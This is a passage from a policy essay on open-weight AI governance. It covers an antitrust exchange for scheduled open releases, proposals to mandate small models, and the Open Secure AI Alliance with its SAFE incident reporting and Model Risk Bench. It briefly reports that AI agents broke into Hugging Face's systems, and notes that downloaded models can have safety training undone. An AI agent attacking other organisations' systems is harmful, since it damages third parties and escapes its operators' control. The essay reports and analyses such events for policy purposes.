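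### Antitrust relief in exchange for open models

While tiers limit what developers may publish, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer of the Manhattan Institute have proposed an exchange that would get closed companies to publish more.

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, and lawyers are unsure how it applies to cooperation on AI safety. Just Security describes company lawyers who will not let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public, and Lawfare suggests that they may have feared scrutiny from regulators if they went further. An agreement to slow development would be riskier. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat it as a deal to restrict output, and that existing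 legal exemptions give only partial protection.

A laboratory would publish independently tested open models on a regular schedule in exchange for an exemption covering security cooperation. No company would have to claim the exemption.

The schedule is meant to make releases of American open models more predictable. Companies release them when they choose, so a business that builds on one cannot count on a successor. Chinese developers have been more dependable, and Hugging Face hosts more than 151,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen.

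A voluntary exchange will mainly attract the companies that lose least from it. Suppose the exemption is worth $100 million a year to a laboratory. If publishing a model good enough to compete with Qwen would cost it $300 million in lost sales, it will decline. If publishing a weaker model would cost only $50 million, it will accept, but few people will switch from Qwen. Congress would have to define "capable" strictly enough to draw users from Qwen without deterring every company from taking part. The institute replies that a suitable range exists but admits that it is narrow.

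The schedule could also pressure the evaluators. If each model had an independent 80% chance of passing, four in a row would pass only 41% of the time. After a failure, the laboratory would have to publish something weaker or miss its date, and customers who had planned around the release would want the evaluator to be lenient.

Some people object to the relief itself. *The "Safety" Cartel*, an aicentral article about existing cooperation between laboratories, argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it. Independent evaluation would partly address this, as long as the evaluators don't take their thresholds from the companies. The exchange would also compensate customers for closer ties between suppliers of closed models by giving them new open ones.

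If governments required companies to release open models, companies could not decline. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes that governments make leading laboratories publish small versions of their main models, and argues that this would help both safety and innovation. Small models would be safer to publish than the main ones and useful for research, but they would do less to win customers from Qwen.

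### What the Open Secure AI Alliance has delivered

Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, days after Hugging Face had disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and went through more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, according to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. The Alliance wants all defenders to have open tools they can run on their own machines.

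NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance launched with at least 35 members and had more than 120 by 4 August. In September it moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that runs many open-source projects. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing at the launch. All three were still absent in October, as was Meta.

Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance have promised very little. The founding statement calls for strong safeguards, rigorous evaluation and clear rules against malicious use, but it does not require any member to test a model before publishing it or to withhold one that fails. The Italian company noze observed in *Open Secure AI Alliance* that the alliance launched without detailed governance, a joint plan of work or a first joint product. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*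 invites members to contribute tools, work on shared standards and help shape guidance for policymakers.

Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that someone at a conference in Prague asked Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, whether the Alliance was only symbolic. He answered that its success would depend on its members' collaboration, pointed to the number of members, and said that hundreds more companies were waiting for approval. He also said Nvidia wanted to get ahead of the debate in Washington about new AI laws. The Alliance is therefore partly a lobbying effort, which would explain why so many companies have joined even though membership requires so little of them.

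Its members have nevertheless contributed useful programs that look for flaws in software, restrict what an AI agent can do, or record what it does. On 4 August Mistral released an open-weight model that checks text and images for unsafe content. Some contributions would have existed anyway. Hugging Face's safe file format for weights was already years old, and GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026) describes the company's membership as an extension of work it was already doing in public.

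The most ambitious project is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes draft guidelines under which organisations would confidentially report accidents and near misses involving AI agents. SAFE would warn those affected, look for recurring failures and publish advice. Aviation has long benefited from similar reporting. In early September SAFE was still a proposal open for comment. OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face, is not a member, which leaves an obvious gap.

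The Alliance's clearest joint product is Model Risk Bench, launched on 1 December. Nvidia developed it with Microsoft and other members, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. It combines a shared list of risks with tests for them and further training to correct the weaknesses found. The company Artificial Analysis already uses the list in a public safety ranking of open and closed models, which also penalises models for refusing legitimate requests. A hospital could use such a ranking to choose between two open models, but the ranking won't stop a criminal from downloading a model and undoing the extra training.

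### Who had to change anything

The staged release of GPT-2 changed what people could download, but only for a few months, and BigCode's removal of code changed what a model was trained on. In both cases the developers were acting on their own work. Licences that forbid certain uses changed the terms attached to model files, and the Open Source Initiative changed what people who are careful about terminology call those models. The Alliance has added tools and tests, but there is no sign yet that it has made any developer delay or alter a release.

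| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it has changed | Futures it could bring nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The developer, for as long as it wishes | The timing of GPT-2 | Defensive decentralised development, if defenders use the time |
| Forbidden-use licences | Downloaders in law; in practice, mainly companies with lawyers | The terms, but not the weights | Open majority behind a closed frontier, if they persuade cautious developers to publish |
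| Definition of open-source AI | Nobody | What people call a model | Publicly provided open AI, if funders require it |
| Tiered release | Developers in countries that adopt it | Nothing yet | Open majority behind a closed frontier; an open period that ends, if the thresholds are too strict |
| Antitrust exchange | Laboratories that claim the relief | Nothing yet | Open majority behind a closed frontier |
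| Open Secure AI Alliance | Nobody | The supply of shared tools and tests | Defensive decentralised development |

None of these instruments would do much to bring about an open frontier. The antitrust exchange is designed to avoid one, since the published models must not threaten the laboratories' main business. If enough developers ignore all of these instruments, the result is unmanaged spread.

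Several of these attempts would be stronger if developers had to comply with them to get a resource they need. A public computing centre could reserve its machines for projects that meet the Initiative's definition and pass the tests for the most open tier. Hugging Face could require results from Model Risk Bench before hosting a very large model. Neither condition would stop a company with its own data centre and website, but smaller developers would have a reason to comply beyond goodwill.
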